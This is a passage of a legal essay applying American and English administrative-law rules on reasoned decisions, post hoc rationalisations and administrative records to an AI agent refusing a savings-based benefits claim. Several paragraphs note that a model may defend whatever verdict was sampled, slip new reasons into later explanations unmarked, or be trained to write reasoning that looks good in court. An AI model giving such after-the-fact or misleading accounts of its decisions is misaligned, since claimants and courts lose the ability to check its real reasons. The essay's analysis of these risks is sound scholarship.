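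In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), Pierce regards *State Farm* as a demanding test that the Supreme Court still applies. His examples include the e-cigarette decision and *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). In *Ohio*, the Court suspended an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to limit pollution across many states because the agency had probably failed to answer a commenter's question about whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

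But Pierce thinks that the Court could weaken the test. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" with a new rule, and does not define "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 1935, eleven years before the Act, the Court upheld an agency's decision because its lawyers could suggest a plausible justification. A majority that favours the literal text of statutes could return to a similar test. Pierce hopes it will not, because each new president now tries to reverse the last one's policies, and requiring agencies to give reasons and evidence limits the swings. American lawyers disagree about how strict the standard should be, so anyone who borrows it for AI agents has to choose.

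### Hennepin County and the missing studies

In August 2026 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied *State Farm* to official documents that cited apparently nonexistent studies. The case, *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), concerned federal grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Congress reserves three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the rest for testing new ideas.

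In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued funding notices with new conditions. Grant recipients would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions, and align with the department's priorities, which ruled out "gender ideology" and anything that "normalizes" sexual activity among minors. Three days later HHS began cancelling existing grants. It cancelled 53 of 67, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Two counties and a Planned Parenthood affiliate that had lost their grants sued, as did a sex education organisation.

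HHS had cited seven public health articles in the notices' discussion of body literacy. The plaintiffs filed a declaration from someone who had tried to look them up and could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five seemed to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals.

Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices "remarkably" cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, and he did not need to, because an invented study cannot support a policy, whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

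The citations were only a small part of the case. HHS had acknowledged that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy, yet it required the subject even in grants that must repeat proven programmes. It gave no reason for also requiring it in every experimental project. It never defined "normalizes", so Hennepin County could only guess why it had lost its grant. It barely acknowledged how far the new policy departed from the old one. At the hearing, government lawyers said that not all the teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper would not rely on qualifications that HHS itself had never made.

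On 19 August, Cooper held that the policy was likely arbitrary and capricious. He stressed that HHS was entitled to its own views on teenage pregnancy, but not to impose conditions that were unreasonable, unexplained or contrary to what Congress intended. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling. He left the grant cancellations in place because it was unclear whether his court could reverse them or whether the plaintiffs had to go to a separate court that hears contract claims against the government.

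The ruling is preliminary and open to appeal. Cooper called his conclusions tentative because he did not yet have the full administrative record. Education Week (2026) reported that the government's lawyers had said little in defence of the policy itself, arguing mainly that the plaintiffs could not bring the case and calling the suit "premature". But the problem with the citations does not depend on how the case ends. The notices had footnotes in the right places, and nobody could have found the fault without looking up the articles.

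### An ozone limit from a chatbot

Fake citations are easy to condemn once someone has checked them. Coglianese gives a harder example in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*. When asked whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone in outdoor air, ChatGPT will recommend a cut from 70 to 60 parts per billion and give plausible reasons, because people have written so much about the subject. Could the head of the EPA adopt the new limit on the basis of that answer alone?

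The number is plausible, since the EPA's own scientific advisers recommended a range of 60 to 70 in 2014. Coglianese nevertheless answers no, because the agency would have to show that it had reviewed the health evidence, compared alternative limits (including the present one) and reached a reasoned judgment. He compares the chatbot to an overconfident taxi driver with a solution for everything. The driver's answer might be correct, but the driver's confidence is not evidence that it is.

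Coglianese thinks an agency can rely on an AI tool if it shows that the tool performs a repeated task better than people do. He also thinks that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary, but he sees a difficulty with one-off choices. The EPA sets basically one national ozone limit, so nobody can test a chatbot on many such limits and count how many it got right. The agency has to justify the particular limit by analysing its consequences.

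This argument is strongest against a chatbot's unsupported answer. An AI agent that retrieved the health studies, modelled several limits and showed its calculations would have done much of the analysis that Coglianese wants. Officials could not dismiss that work as they would a taxi driver's opinion, though they would still have to check it and make the decision their own.

Deciding savings claims, unlike setting ozone limits, is a repeated task, so the benefits office could test its agent on thousands of past claims. If the agent was right 98 per cent of the time, that would be a good reason to use it but not an adequate reason to refuse this woman's claim, because she needs to know what the agent concluded about her sister's 2,000.

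### Three refusal letters

Suppose the agent can send the woman any of three letters. The shortest is boilerplate:

> We have refused your claim because you do not meet the conditions for this benefit. You have one month to appeal.

This fails every test. Like the letter in *Tourus Records*, it gives only a conclusion. It does not identify the condition, so she cannot tell whether the problem is her savings, her age or a missing form.

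The agent could easily write something more polished:

> Thank you for your claim. We have carefully considered all the information you sent us. To qualify, you must have savings of no more than 10,000. Your bank account holds 11,400, and the law does not allow us to make exceptions. We know this will be disappointing and have enclosed details of other support.

This letter is clear and polite, and its figures are correct, but it is inadequate because it does not address the only real issue in the woman's claim, which is whose money the 2,000 is. It would be adequate for a claimant who had 11,400 and disputed nothing. The sentence about considering everything does not help, since an agent could put it in every letter. A lenient American judge might infer that the office had rejected her account, but an agent that had overlooked her account could have written the same letter. She could also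 show the prejudice that *Porter* requires, because she would qualify if the office accepted her account.

An adequate letter deals with the disputed money:

> Your bank account holds 11,400. You told us that 2,000 of this belongs to your sister. We have counted it as yours because the account is in your name alone, your statements for the past year show no payment from her, and you sent us nothing else to show that the money is hers. Without the 2,000, you would have 9,400 and would qualify. If your sister gave you the money in cash, you can send us a signed statement from her or any messages about it, and we will look at your claim again. You have one month to appeal.

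This passes because she can see which fact decided the claim, why the agent did not accept her account, and what evidence might change the result. It is not much longer than the polished letter, and all the added length concerns the disputed 2,000.

The decision may still be wrong. Perhaps her sister did hand over the cash, and an appeal tribunal would believe them both. The woman also can't tell from the letter whether the agent checked a year of statements, because it could have written the same words without opening them.

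## The rule against reasons supplied afterwards

The best of the three letters would be much less useful if the benefits office wrote it only after the woman sued. Suppose she gets the polished letter and sues, and the office's lawyers then give the full explanation about her sister's 2,000. The explanation may be sensible, but the court cannot tell whether it played any part in the refusal. American courts generally will not uphold a decision on the basis of such an explanation. The rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company, which went to the Supreme Court twice and ended differently each time.

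### The managers' shares

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utility companies in thirteen states, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganisation. The SEC objected to the early plans, and the process lasted until 1940. Meanwhile, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. The fourth plan would have converted preferred shares into common stock in a new company, giving the managers more than 10 per cent of it. They had paid about $328,000 for shares that would then have a book value of nearly $1.2 million.

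The SEC found no dishonesty. The managers had hidden nothing and had paid a fair price, but the SEC decided that managers owe shareholders a duty not to trade while a reorganisation is pending. It approved the plan only on condition that they surrender the shares for what they had paid, plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was simply applying principles that courts had laid down for people in positions of trust.

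In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943), the SEC had based its order on a principle it attributed to the courts, that managers may not buy their own company's shares during a reorganisation. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replied that courts had laid down no such principle and do not forbid managers to buy shares merely because they are managers. The SEC's lawyers made a better argument, that a strict ban might be wise even for honest managers because managers control the timing of a reorganisation and can withdraw or amend the plan whenever they like. Frankfurter accepted that Congress had given the SEC the power to make that judgment. But the SEC had not made it, and the Court had to measure the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

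He compared the SEC to a jury. An appeal court usually upholds a correct judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong legal reason, because the appeal court could have supplied the right one itself. But it cannot do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find. Similarly, only the SEC could decide what was fair to investors, so the Court sent the case back.

Three of the seven justices who took part dissented. Justice Black thought that the SEC's reasons were already clear and that the Court was only making the agency "use more words".

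When the managers asked for the same treatment as other shareholders, the SEC refused them again in 1945. This time it relied on its own experience instead of the trustee cases. It said that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have the temptation and the means to encourage the public to sell cheaply, and that proving they had resisted would be practically impossible. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this order in 1947. Justice Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote that the remand had obliged the SEC to "deal with the problem afresh" and that its earlier mistake had not given the managers a right to the shares.

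Justice Jackson, who had been in the 1943 majority, was furious, because the order, the evidence and the statute were all unchanged. He wrote that judicial review had become "a hopeless formality for the litigant". He also pointed out that the Court was deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the SEC had never faced.

Lawyers call the two decisions *Chenery I* and *Chenery II*. The second is better known for letting agencies develop policy case by case instead of by general rules, and *Chenery II Revisited* (Deacon, 2024) describes increasingly heated calls to overturn that part of it. Together, the decisions mean that a court may not repair an agency's explanation, but the agency may decide again and give a better one. The managers still lost the shares, but the SEC had to commit itself to a theory about conflicts of interest that they could attack.

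### Lawyers and Cabinet secretaries

The ban on "post hoc rationalizations" got its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962). Under union pressure, many large trucking companies had refused to exchange freight with small Nebraska firms that were resisting the union. The Interstate Commerce Commission could have ordered the large companies to end the refusal. Instead it licensed a new company, owned by the small firms, to run long-distance routes. It did not explain why it preferred this remedy.

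In court, the Commission's lawyers said that an order would not have worked. Justice White, who later wrote *State Farm*, replied that the Commission had never found this and that the evidence suggested otherwise. Reasons that lawyers think of later often have this weakness, because nobody tested them against the evidence when the agency made its decision. Three years after *Burlington*, in *Labor Board v. Metropolitan Ins. Co.*, the Court also refused to let lawyers explain why an agency had treated apparently similar cases differently.

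In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a Cabinet secretary supplied the late reasons. The case concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had arrived in the United States as children work and protected them from deportation. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme on the ground that it was unlawful. A district court in Washington found her legal explanation inadequate. It delayed its order so that the department could give a better explanation (Wolfman, 2021).

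Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memo that left Duke's decision in place and added policy reasons. She argued, among other things, that DACA encouraged illegal immigration, and said she would end it even if it was lawful.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that the department could either explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons and whatever procedures that decision required. Nielsen had chosen the first option, so she could elaborate on Duke's reason but not add others. Constitutional Law Reporter (2020) quotes the opinion as saying that an agency must "defend its actions based on the reasons it gave when it ...". Duke's reason was not enough because, even if the work permits and other benefits were unlawful, she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation.

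The next administration chose the second option. It had ended a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico, but a court found its first memo ending the policy inadequate. In October 2021 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas issued another memo with much longer reasons. An appeals court would not treat this as a new decision. Eidelson, a Harvard law professor, filed a brief stressing how the case differed from *Regents*. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022) the Supreme Court held that Mayorkas had made a new decision, and it rejected the complaint that he had done so with a closed mind. So although an agency may not attach new reasons to an old decision, it may make a new decision with the same result, even if the official in charge wanted that result all along.

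### Ermakov

English courts apply a similar rule less strictly. In *Ermakov* (1995), a man who had moved from Greece to London applied to Westminster council for housing. He said that harassment had driven his family out of their home. The council refused, saying it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the man sued, the responsible officer swore that this had not been the real reason. The officer said he had been prepared to accept the harassment but thought the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece anyway.

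The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this. Later evidence may clarify the stated reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct or add to them, for example where a typist left out some words. It may not contradict or replace them. Later judges have also asked whether the new reasons match the old ones, and how likely it is that someone composed them to defend the decision.

This gives an English judge more discretion than *Regents* gives an American one. Since 2015, Parliament has widened the gap by generally requiring courts to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. A council that gave bad reasons can therefore sometimes keep its decision because the judge predicts that it would have decided the same way anyway. *Chenery* was meant to stop judges from making that kind of prediction.

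### Arguments about the rule

Congress does not have to give reasons for a statute, and courts may uphold one on grounds that Congress never mentioned. Courts are stricter with agencies, and Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, explains this by the source of an agency's power. Congress delegates that power on conditions, such as requiring the agency to find that a plan is unfair to investors. If the accountable officials never made and explained that judgment, they have not met the condition, and neither a judge nor a lawyer can meet it for them.

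Stack's account fits *Chenery I* well, but it fits *Regents* less well because Nielsen had the power to end DACA herself. Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), argues that Roberts relied instead on the public's ability to hold the government responsible. For months the Trump administration had told voters that the law required it to end DACA. In her memo, Nielsen took responsibility for choosing to end it, but hardly anyone noticed. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers and found no mention of the memo in the following week. If the Court had accepted the memo, the government could have won on grounds it had never had to defend in public.

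Eidelson, who represented some of the DACA challengers, concedes that the public has little interest in the vast majority of agency decisions. The woman's benefit claim is one of these, so Roberts's concern that late reasons make people and courts "chase a moving target" matters more to her. She uses the refusal letter to decide whether to appeal and what evidence to collect. If the office can change its reason at the hearing, she may have spent weeks getting her sister's statement for nothing.

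Critics think the rule wastes time. *Chenery unmasked* (2012) quotes Judge Patricia Wald, who sat on the federal appeals court that hears many agency cases. She wrote that if she relaxed any part of the law on reasons, it would be this one, because lawyers must keep quiet about a winning explanation even when "everyone knows" that the agency would happily adopt it. *Chenery unmasked* argues that the court in *Chenery* was wrong to make the rule absolute, because late reasons are sometimes sensible, and that courts now respond by "cheating", which leaves the law confused. It adds that judges invented the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, so they could replace it with a more flexible one.

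There is good evidence that courts sometimes evade the rule. Eidelson cites research by Nicholas Bagley showing that every federal appeals court has upheld faulty agency decisions when it was confident the agency would decide the same way again. The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* reports Professor Merrill as saying that the rule increases the number of decisions courts send back to agencies. The rule does not apply in ordinary appeals, where the winning side can defend a judgment on any ground the record supports.

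At the same debate, Professor Levin defended the rule as a limit on agencies' power. The Supreme Court has not relaxed it. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), an appeals court found legal errors in the regulator's reasons for banning a banker but upheld the ban because it thought the evidence supported it. The justices unanimously sent the case back to the regulator. A court need not send a case back when the law required the agency to reach the same result, but a strong hunch about what the agency would do is not enough.

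A judge's hunch that a remand will change nothing can also be wrong. Dissenting in *Regents*, Justice Kavanaugh predicted that sending the case back would only cause delay, since the department could reissue Nielsen's memo under a new title. According to Eidelson, the department did not stick to the substance of her memo, and DACA survived. One case cannot show how often this happens, but Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in a 1990 study that challengers eventually won major changes after about 40 per cent of remands. The critics are right that many remands change nothing, but they have not shown that judges can identify those cases beforehand.

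### Three moments when an AI agent can give reasons

An AI agent's explanation is harder to date from its text, because a language model can write much the same paragraph about the sister's money before it decides, just after, or a month later.

A model produces text in small pieces, and each new piece depends on the text so far. If the agent first works through the woman's bank statements in a chain of thought and then writes "refuse", the reasons were already written when it reached the verdict and could have influenced it. Experiments on faithfulness are needed to find out whether they did.

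The instructions for many systems call for a verdict followed by a short rationale, as when US officials had ChatGPT begin with "Yes" or "No" in reviewing humanities grants. Once the model has written "refuse", everything after it is a continuation of a refusal. Suppose the model gave "refuse" a 55 per cent chance and "grant" 45 per cent, and the software picked between them at random according to those odds. The model would probably go on to defend whichever word was picked, and the letter would not show how close the woman had come to being paid.

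The model that writes such a letter processes the whole claim before it writes a word, and its rationale can draw on the results. The rationale may therefore be accurate, but the reader has no reasoning written before the verdict to compare it with.

This rationale is legally on time because courts look at when the agency acted, and the office acts when it sends the letter, not when the model writes "refuse". Human officials also often decide before they write anything. But judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a result, failed, and changed their minds. An agent that must give its verdict first and cannot revise it has no chance to do the same. The office could easily fix this by asking for findings before the verdict, or by letting the agent withdraw a verdict that its findings do not support.

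Many current models write a long chain of thought, hidden from the user, before they produce the visible answer. A letter that begins with "refuse" may therefore follow several pages of reasoning about whose money the 2,000 was, so the order of the visible text reveals little about the order of the reasoning. The office needs the hidden text to show what the agent wrote before the verdict. If the supplier releases only a summary, the office has an account written afterwards. Even the full text may not contain reasons that came before the verdict, since a model can also state its conclusion in the first line of its hidden reasoning.

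The last opportunity comes when the woman phones a month later and an employee types "Why did we refuse this claim?" The software sends the model the question with whatever it has kept from the case, and the model computes a new reply. If the office saved the complete run and still uses the same version of the model, the model can process the same material again, and its reply may be informative. If the office kept only the letter, or the supplier has since updated the model, the reply is more like a new employee's guess from a colleague's file. The wording of the question also affects the reply, because "why did we refuse" invites a defence of the refusal.

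Under *Regents* and *Ermakov*, the office could use such a reply to clarify a reason it had already given, preferably one that the log of the original run confirms, but not to add a new reason. It could easily break this rule by mistake, because the model may add a new reason in the middle of a fluent, helpful explanation without marking it as new.

### The missed deadline

Suppose the office sent the adequate letter, explaining that it had counted the 2,000 because nothing showed that the money belonged to the woman's sister. The woman challenges the refusal and produces messages in which her sister asks her to look after the cash. The office asks the agent to review the file before the hearing, and the agent finds that the woman missed a deadline by nine days. The office now says that the refusal was right anyway.

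If the rules allow late claims for a good reason, an American court applying *Chenery* would not uphold the refusal on the ground of lateness, because the office must decide whether her reason was good enough and has not done so. She may have been in hospital or posted the form on time, but she had no cause to mention either because the letter was about savings. An English court would probably agree under *Ermakov*, since citing lateness does not clarify the reason given in the letter. It might still refuse her a remedy if it was highly likely that the office would have rejected the claim as late.

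The answer changes if the deadline is absolute and she admits missing it. The office must then refuse the claim, so sending it back would be pointless even after *Calcutt*. An appeal tribunal with power to decide the claim afresh could also consider the deadline, provided it gave her a chance to respond. The rule against late reasons would not prevent this, because the tribunal would be making its own decision rather than reviewing the office's.

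The log might show that the agent had calculated the nine days during the original run. This would prove that the office had not invented the point for the hearing. But the agent could have noticed the delay without giving it any weight, and the office did not mention it to her. It would be safer to treat the deadline as a new ground and let her answer it.

### What a remand must require

If the court sends the claim back, *Chenery II* allows the office to refuse it again for the new reason. This takes work for human officials. The SEC needed about two years to reconsider the managers' shares, and an official with a heavy caseload may decide that a weak refusal is not worth defending twice. An agent can write a new justification in seconds and, if the court rejects it, ten more for the lawyers to choose from.

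Repeated remands already harm people in cases that don't involve AI. *Taking it on the Chenery*, an article on disability benefits, argues that the rule worsens long-running conflicts between the courts and the agency, because a court that finds a mistake must generally send the claim back to the agency instead of enforcing its own precedents directly. The claimant then has to wait for the same agency to decide again.

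If a court asks the benefits office only for a better explanation, the office will supply one, so the court should ask for a new decision instead. That requires giving the agent the woman's claim, her sister's messages and the correct legal rule, but not the old refusal or an instruction to defend it. Either of those would recreate the problem of the letter that started from its answer. The agent should also set out its findings before it reaches a decision.

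The office must also keep a record of every run. Suppose it runs the agent ten times, gets seven approvals and three refusals, and sends the claimant the most convincing refusal. That letter would be misleading even if its reasons were exactly what the agent wrote before its verdict. The office should fix the number of runs in advance and disclose all the results. If the results conflict, an official should look at the claim.

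Before deciding on a new ground such as the deadline, the office should also tell the woman about it and check how it treated other people who applied nine days late. If it paid them, it should explain why her case is different. This comparison helps because a model can easily write a plausible reason for one refusal but cannot change how the office treated last year's claims.

If the office has preserved the exact version of the agent that refused the claim, it can correct the mistake, run the original claim again many times and count how often the result changes. This helps judges decide whether the mistake made a difference, and they have never been able to run such a test on a human official. If the agent approves the claim in most of the corrected runs, the mistake clearly mattered. If it refuses the claim every time, the mistake probably did not affect the outcome, but the office still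 owes the claimant a good reason for refusing.

These conditions go further than current American law. *Biden v. Texas* did not require Mayorkas to approach the question with an open mind, which is reasonable for a politician whose government had promised voters a change of policy. A benefits agent has no mandate to prefer refusals, so the office has less excuse for steering it towards refusal.

The number of attempts should also be limited. The Social Security Act already lets federal courts reverse a denial of disability benefits "with or without" sending the case back, and judges sometimes order payment when the evidence is clear. A court could do the same for the woman if it also overturned the office's second refusal and the evidence showed that she qualified. The court could also order the office to pay her while reconsidering her case, so that she does not bear the cost of the delay.

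## The record rule and the records an AI agent would need

A court can tell whether a reason is new, or whether the agent had the evidence it cites, only if the office kept the papers from the original decision. In the United States, the record rule requires a court to judge a decision on the administrative record, not on material assembled later.

### What belongs to the record

The Supreme Court gave the rule its modern form in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which concerned a six-lane highway that would have destroyed 26 acres of a 342-acre park in Memphis. Congress had allowed federal funding for such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary of Transportation approved it without explaining why no alternative met that standard. When residents and conservation groups sued, the lower courts based their rulings only on affidavits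 that the two sides had submitted for the lawsuit.

The department had a file on the route, but the lower courts had not based their review on it. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review the "whole record", and the justices held that this meant the full record before the Secretary when he made his decision. They sent the case back for a trial judge to examine that record. The judge found that the Secretary had never properly decided whether there was an alternative. In 1973 the Secretary refused to approve the route, and Interstate 40 now loops north of the park.

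An appeals court thought the official had twice explained his refusal of the proposed South Carolina bank so badly that a judge should hear new evidence from both sides. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that review had to focus on "the administrative record already in existence". A judge who could not follow the explanation could get more of it from the official, by affidavit or testimony. If the record did not support the official's finding, the application had to go back to him.

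Courts usually define the whole record as everything the decision-makers considered, including evidence against their decision. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Oliver* (2021), the federal trial court in Washington quoted earlier rulings that the record includes subordinates' work if the decision-maker relied on it, and that a document need not "literally pass before the eyes" of the final decision-maker. If an official at the benefits office signs the agent's refusals in batches, the record would therefore include what the agent read, even if the official saw only the last page.

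The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, tried to define the vague word "considered" in a 2013 recommendation on rulemaking. Under its definition, a document counts as considered only if someone with real responsibility for the rule reviewed it with at least some attention to its contents. Officials need not include in the record everything they came across while "rummaging through a file drawer", but they may not leave out a document because they disagreed with it. ACUS lists the public's submissions separately, so a comment belongs in the record even if nobody read it.

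Agencies still differ in what they put in the record. According to PEER, an organisation of public employees who work on the environment, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's guidance is to include evidence contrary to the agency's position, while the Environmental Protection Agency's is generally to leave out documents that contain only staff advice or opinions.

### Who compiles it, and what they can leave out

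The agency compiles the record of its own decision. ACUS recommends that the agency appoint a custodian to collect the papers from an early stage, and that an official certify the contents to the court with an index. Courts then presume the record is complete unless the challenger produces clear evidence otherwise. England has no equivalent file, so an English claimant would depend on the office's duty of candour to learn what the agent had read.

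Two federal appeals courts also let agencies leave deliberative papers, such as a memo advising the decision-maker what to do, out of the record. The D.C. Circuit's *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross* (2019) concerned a plan for counting the unwanted fish that boats throw back. The court ruled that the agency did not have to produce its deliberative papers or even list them in a privilege log, which shows what a party is withholding and why.

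The Ninth Circuit adopted the same rule in *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024), a dispute over logging diseased trees near an Oregon lake. The court reasoned that it reviews the reasons an agency gave, so papers written to help the agency decide are ordinarily irrelevant. But it added that the privilege for deliberative papers does not cover facts the agency relied on, and that a judge can check whether a paper is deliberative.

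Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by three colleagues, objected that this would let agencies "sanitize the record". She argued that the presumption of completeness means only that officials probably did what the law required, and can't determine what the law requires them to include. She also pointed out that challengers cannot dispute the omission of a document they have never heard of. In one case, the Bureau of Land Management had assumed that any paper its staff had not put in the case file was deliberative, so relevant papers could go missing without anyone acting in bad faith. The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*.

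Judges sometimes require more than the record an agency files. They can question officials if the agency made no findings at the time of its decision, as in *Overton Park*, or if challengers make a strong showing of bad faith. They can also complete a record that omits something the agency considered, but trial courts have asked challengers to identify the specific document and give reasonable grounds for thinking that officials considered it. Missing documents became an issue in the litigation over humanities grants that officials cancelled with ChatGPT's help.

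The record rule binds challengers too. Oceana, the conservation group in the fishing case, relied on a 2009 study suggesting that video cameras could be cheaper than human observers. It apparently had not mentioned the study when it commented on the proposed rule, so the D.C. Circuit held that the agency did not have to address it. By the same logic, the woman could not win a review of this kind with messages from her sister that the office had never received. The rule is less strict in some benefit cases. The Social Security Act lets a federal court send a claim back for important new evidence if the claimant had a good reason for not producing it earlier, and a British benefits tribunal can consider evidence that the office never had.

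This restriction is harder on claimants when an agent decides within minutes. A conservation group has lawyers and weeks to comment on a proposed rule. The woman may not find out that she needed a letter from her sister until the agent has refused her claim and closed the record. An office that wants to hold her to the record should make the agent ask her about the 2,000 before deciding.

### The contents of an agent's record

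For an official, "everything considered" is partly a matter of memory. For an agent, the software can save almost all of it. Applied to the savings claim, the rule would cover at least these items:

| Item | In the savings claim | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The office's directions to the agent, any hidden instructions from the supplier, and the savings guidance in force that day | The working rule may be here, for example "treat money in a sole-name account as the claimant's" |
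| Documents retrieved | The claim form, bank statements and letters, both as originals and as the text that reached the model | A scanner can skip a page or turn 1,140 into 11,400 |
| Tool calls | Each search or database query, its exact wording, the time and the result | A search under a misspelt name finds nothing, and the agent may then report that there is no evidence |
| Model version and settings | The exact model, the settings that control randomness, and the version of the surrounding software | An update can change how the agent treats the same facts |
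| Outputs | Every draft, verdict and message, including those from abandoned runs | The office may have kept only the run it liked |
| Human edits | Who changed or approved the text, what they changed, and when | The official's reasons may differ from the agent's |

Some of these items have no close counterpart in an official's file. If an agent's search returns forty documents and the agent opens three, the other thirty-seven are like the papers in the drawer. ACUS would let officials leave such papers out of the record because nobody paid attention to their contents. But software can easily list all forty documents and mark the three that the agent opened. A challenger could use that list to decide what to ask for, which would partly meet Berzon's objection.

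Training data are harder to classify, because some of the text a model learned from may have influenced the refusal indirectly. An administrative record doesn't include an official's schooling, and including the vast amount of text a model learned from would be just as impractical. But if the agent writes that people rarely keep 2,000 in cash for a relative, and nothing it retrieved supports this, it has used a factual claim as evidence against the woman, and neither she nor a judge can check the source. The office should require the agent to find a source for such a claim or leave it out.

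Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, recommend a similar list for agencies that write rules with AI. They suggest disclosing the model and its supplier, the stages at which staff used it, the inputs, and how staff reviewed the outputs. They also expect that a court would rarely look into the use of AI if the final rule was well explained, unless it had another reason for suspicion. If they are right, most agent logs will never reach a judge. An office still has to save every log, because it can't know which refusals will end up in court.

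### Is chain of thought evidence or deliberation?

The table leaves out the agent's chain of thought. The appeals courts ruled on officials' papers, so their rulings apply to a chain of thought only by analogy, and the analogy can support either including it or leaving it out.

A lawyer for the office would compare the model's written reasoning to a junior official's memo, since the model tries out arguments, abandons some and arrives at a recommendation. Under *Oceana* and *Blue Mountains*, such a memo stays out of the record. Judges also avoid probing how officials reached their conclusions, and picking through a model's false starts would be similar. Disclosure could also make the reasoning less useful for finding mistakes. If claimants' lawyers could quote every abandoned thought, suppliers would have a reason to train models to write reasoning that looks good in court.

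The woman's lawyer would reply that the privilege exists so that staff can give frank advice without worrying about how it will look in public, and a model has no job or reputation to protect. The lawyer could also cite Berzon's argument that *Overton Park* discouraged judges from questioning officials after a decision, but did not concern papers that already existed when the officials made it, which include a saved chain of thought. The privilege also does not protect factual information that the agency relied on, and a line such as "the March statement shows a cash deposit of 2,000" is a factual finding about the evidence.

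The office has the better argument when the agent only advises an official who actually makes the decision. When the agent decides alone, it is not advising anyone, and its chain of thought may be the only text written before the decision that contains any findings. The case for letting the office withhold that text seems weak. In both cases the office should save the text, because a judge can read a disputed document privately before ruling on it but cannot review one that has been deleted. The text would be evidence of what the model wrote, which may differ from what drove its decision.

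### Why running the agent again may give a different answer

An agent may respond differently to the same claim the second time, so a judge who would rather rerun the claim than hear an argument about papers may not see what the agent originally did.

One reason is that the software usually chooses each piece of text partly by chance. The office can switch this off and always take the most likely piece, but small differences can remain because computers round numbers as they calculate, which makes the order of the steps matter. In a standard number format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the calculations can vary with how busy the servers are. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change which one the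 software chooses.

An agent can magnify the difference, because one changed word in a search may bring back a different document, and everything the agent does next depends on that document. By the time of the hearing, the supplier may also have retired the model, the office may have rewritten the instructions, and the woman's bank balance will almost certainly be different.

The office can remove the last group of problems by saving the model and giving it the stored query results instead of running the queries again. If the agent refused the claim in nine out of ten such reruns, that would be useful evidence of how it tends to behave, but it would not establish what happened in March. A rerun is also new material created after the decision, so under *Camp* it could not replace the original record.

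### Two rulings on software nobody could check

Courts faced similar problems before public bodies used language models. In the Netherlands, authorities granted permits based on a program called AERIUS, which calculated how much nitrogen a farm or other project would deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms, and in May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such a program can be a "black box" to people who cannot check its choices, data and assumptions, which puts them at a disadvantage in court. It held that the responsible ministers had to publish all of those choices, data and assumptions in good time, in an accessible form, and without waiting for a request.

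The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2018 to automated valuations of homes for tax. The nitrogen scheme collapsed in 2019 because it had counted on future environmental improvements that were not certain enough under EU nature law, a problem that publishing the calculations could not fix.

The American case, *Houston Federation of Teachers*, also dates from May 2017. Houston's school district rated its teachers with scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results, and used low scores as a ground for dismissal. SAS treated its code as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce them with the information they had. A federal magistrate judge held that the teachers could take their constitutional claim of unfair procedure to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes.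 Their other constitutional claims failed.

The judge wrote that if a public body makes serious decisions with an algorithm too secret for fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using it for those decisions. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. The parties settled that October. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

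The Dutch remedy was to publish the model's workings, and the American remedy was to stop using the other model for dismissals. A benefits office that cannot get the necessary records from its supplier may likewise have to stop using an AI agent for its decisions. Both earlier programs were easier to check than a language model, at least in principle, because an expert with the code and the data could have recomputed a result. The code and the data may not be enough to do this for a language model, so the saved log of the run matters more.

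### Three designs for keeping records

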